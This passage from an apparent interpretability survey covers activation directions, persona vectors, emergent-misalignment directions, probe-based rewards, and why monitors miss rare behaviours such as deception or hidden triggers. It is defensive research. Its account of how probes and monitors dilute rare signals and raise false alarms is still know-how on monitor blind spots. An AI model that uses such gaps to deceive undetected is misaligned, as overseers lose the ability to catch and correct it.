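The AGOP of the network itself points mostly along the dormant unit. It measures how the output would respond to a change in the activations, whether or not they ever change in that way. The output can therefore be sensitive to a direction that the network doesn't use, just as a direction can be predictive without being used.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition that Makelov and colleagues use. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-unit example supports the objection to the definition, because the third unit's direction is itself the sum of a disconnected vector and a dormant one at right angles to it:

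$$(0,0,1) = \left(\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right) + \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right).$$

Moving along the vector (1/3, −1/3, 2/3) does not change y, and the activations never vary along (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so by this standard the correct answer is also an illusion.

The main question is whether individual units have a special status. If each has its own nonlinearity, as inside a transformer's feed-forward layers, there is some reason to treat "disconnected" and "dormant" as facts about units. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so which directions count as disconnected or dormant depends on how the analyst divides up the space. A more neutral check is whether the patched activation resembles ones that occur on real inputs. In the example, only patching along the difference in means passes this check, because it changes both copies of x together, but half of that direction's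 squared length lies on a unit that the output ignores.

### Persona and misalignment directions

Researchers have also tested directions by using them to predict or prevent changes in a model during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. A language model takes a plain-language description of a trait and writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between the mean activations of responses that show the trait and responses that do not.

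Across models fine-tuned on various datasets, the shift in activations along a persona vector correlated strongly with the change in the trait, including unintended changes. Projections onto the vector also identified training examples likely to cause such changes. Unlike monitoring, screening training data does not require the vector to represent the trait completely, because a developer can discard the suspicious examples it identifies even if it misses others.

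Chen and colleagues also added the vector for an unwanted trait *during* fine-tuning, a method they call preventative steering. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights don't need to change as much to produce it. The developer removes the vector after fine-tuning. *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* tests the method on Qwen2.5-7B in a case where fine-tuning on new facts makes the model hallucinate more. The experiments measure hallucination, whether the model has learned the facts, and how well it does on a general knowledge test. The last two matter because a vector for hallucination might also suppress the learning of new facts.

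*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) provides stronger evidence of a shared direction. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice. Soligo and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from one fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B and removed it from the activations of others. This greatly reduced misaligned behaviour, even in versions fine-tuned on different datasets and with larger changes to the weights.

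Removing a direction faces the same objection as patching. In the three-unit example, removing the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 sets the output to zero, although the output normally depends on the third unit alone. But Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from differences between mean activations, rather than by searching for directions that change the output, so it reflects variation that occurs in the model. Removing it also worked on fine-tuned versions that they had not used to estimate it, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident.

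To study the mechanism, they fine-tuned a version with only nine rank-one adapters, small additions to the weights that can each write along only one direction. Six adapters contributed to general misalignment and two to misalignment in the training domain alone. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour broadly through only a few directions. All the versions came from the same original model, so misalignment acquired during pretraining, or in another model, may not be as simple.

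Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probes as a source of reward in reinforcement learning. Its method reduced hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B by 58 per cent when the model ran together with the probes, at about one ninetieth of the cost per intervention of using a language model as the judge. Goodfire reports that the probe still works as a monitor after training, although rewarding the model for its probe readings could have made them less informative. This result is encouraging for hallucination but may not extend to properties such as deception, for which reliable labels are harder to obtain.

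### Behaviour on rare inputs

All these methods work best when the behaviour is common in the analyst's data. As with the hidden trigger, averaging over inputs makes a rare direction's share of the AGOP tiny. If the output has a gradient of length 1 along some direction on 1 input in 10,000, and none along it on the rest, that direction contributes 0.0001 to the AGOP, while a direction with the same gradient on every input contributes 1. The rare direction would need a gradient 100 times as large to contribute as much.

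Even this small contribution appears only if the sample includes an active input. A random sample of 500 prompts has about a 5 per cent chance of including one, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000 prompts. If the sample contains none, the estimated AGOP has no trace of the direction, so no cut-off can recover it. Weak features that networks learn late have the same problem, though a rare behaviour can still be strong when it occurs.

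Even when the direction for deception is known, a monitor that uses it can raise mostly false alarms if deception is rare. If 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, a monitor as good as the probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive responses in a million, but it would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent. A probe with an AUROC of 0.99 may or may not reach that rate, and measuring a rate that low takes tens of thousands of ordinary responses.

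The simplest remedy is to collect data in which the behaviour is common. If half the inputs in a targeted sample activate the rare direction, its contribution rises from 0.0001 to 0.5, and a few hundred examples are enough to detect it. Labelled datasets for probes already do this, typically with about as many positive examples as negative ones. However, the analyst has to know what to collect. The sleeper-agent probe did not need examples of the behaviour, but that case may be exceptional.

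Developers can also use steering to generate the missing examples. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to produce unfaithful, toxic, hallucinated and sycophantic responses. Each steering vector came from 128 pairs of examples. They replaced the real bad examples in a training set with the steered responses, trained a separate language model as a detector, and tested it on real data. For three of the four behaviours, steered data produced better detectors than prompted data did.

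However, only 41 of the 136 steering configurations beat prompting. Stronger steering made the target behaviour more pronounced but the responses less coherent and less varied, and moderate strengths produced the best detectors. The smaller model also steered better than the larger one, which complicates the observation in the *Science* paper that newer and larger models were more steerable. The loss of variety is a particular concern for completeness, because steered examples all come from a direction that the analyst has already found. A detector trained on them may learn little about forms of the behaviour that lie along other directions.

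Averaging a probe's readings over a long text causes the same dilution. If the probe gives a reading of 1 on ten consecutive tokens out of 1,000 and 0 on the rest, the average is 0.01. Another remedy is to take the highest average over any short window, which is 1 in this example if the window is ten tokens long. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) describes probes that take such a maximum. They detected harmful content in long inputs far better than probes that average over all tokens, even though their training data contained no long inputs.

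An analyst can apply the same idea to gradients by examining each input's gradient before averaging. The analyst removes the part that lies in the main subspace and looks for inputs with an unusually large remainder. For the rare direction above, an active input leaves a remainder of length one, however small the direction's eigenvalue. In a real network every input leaves some remainder, so the resulting list of inputs to investigate will include false alarms. The method also requires at least one active input in the sample. Comparing the weights with the AGOP, as Boix-Adsera and colleagues' counterexample suggests, does not require an active input in the sample, because the weights can retain a trace of rare training examples that the analyst never sees.
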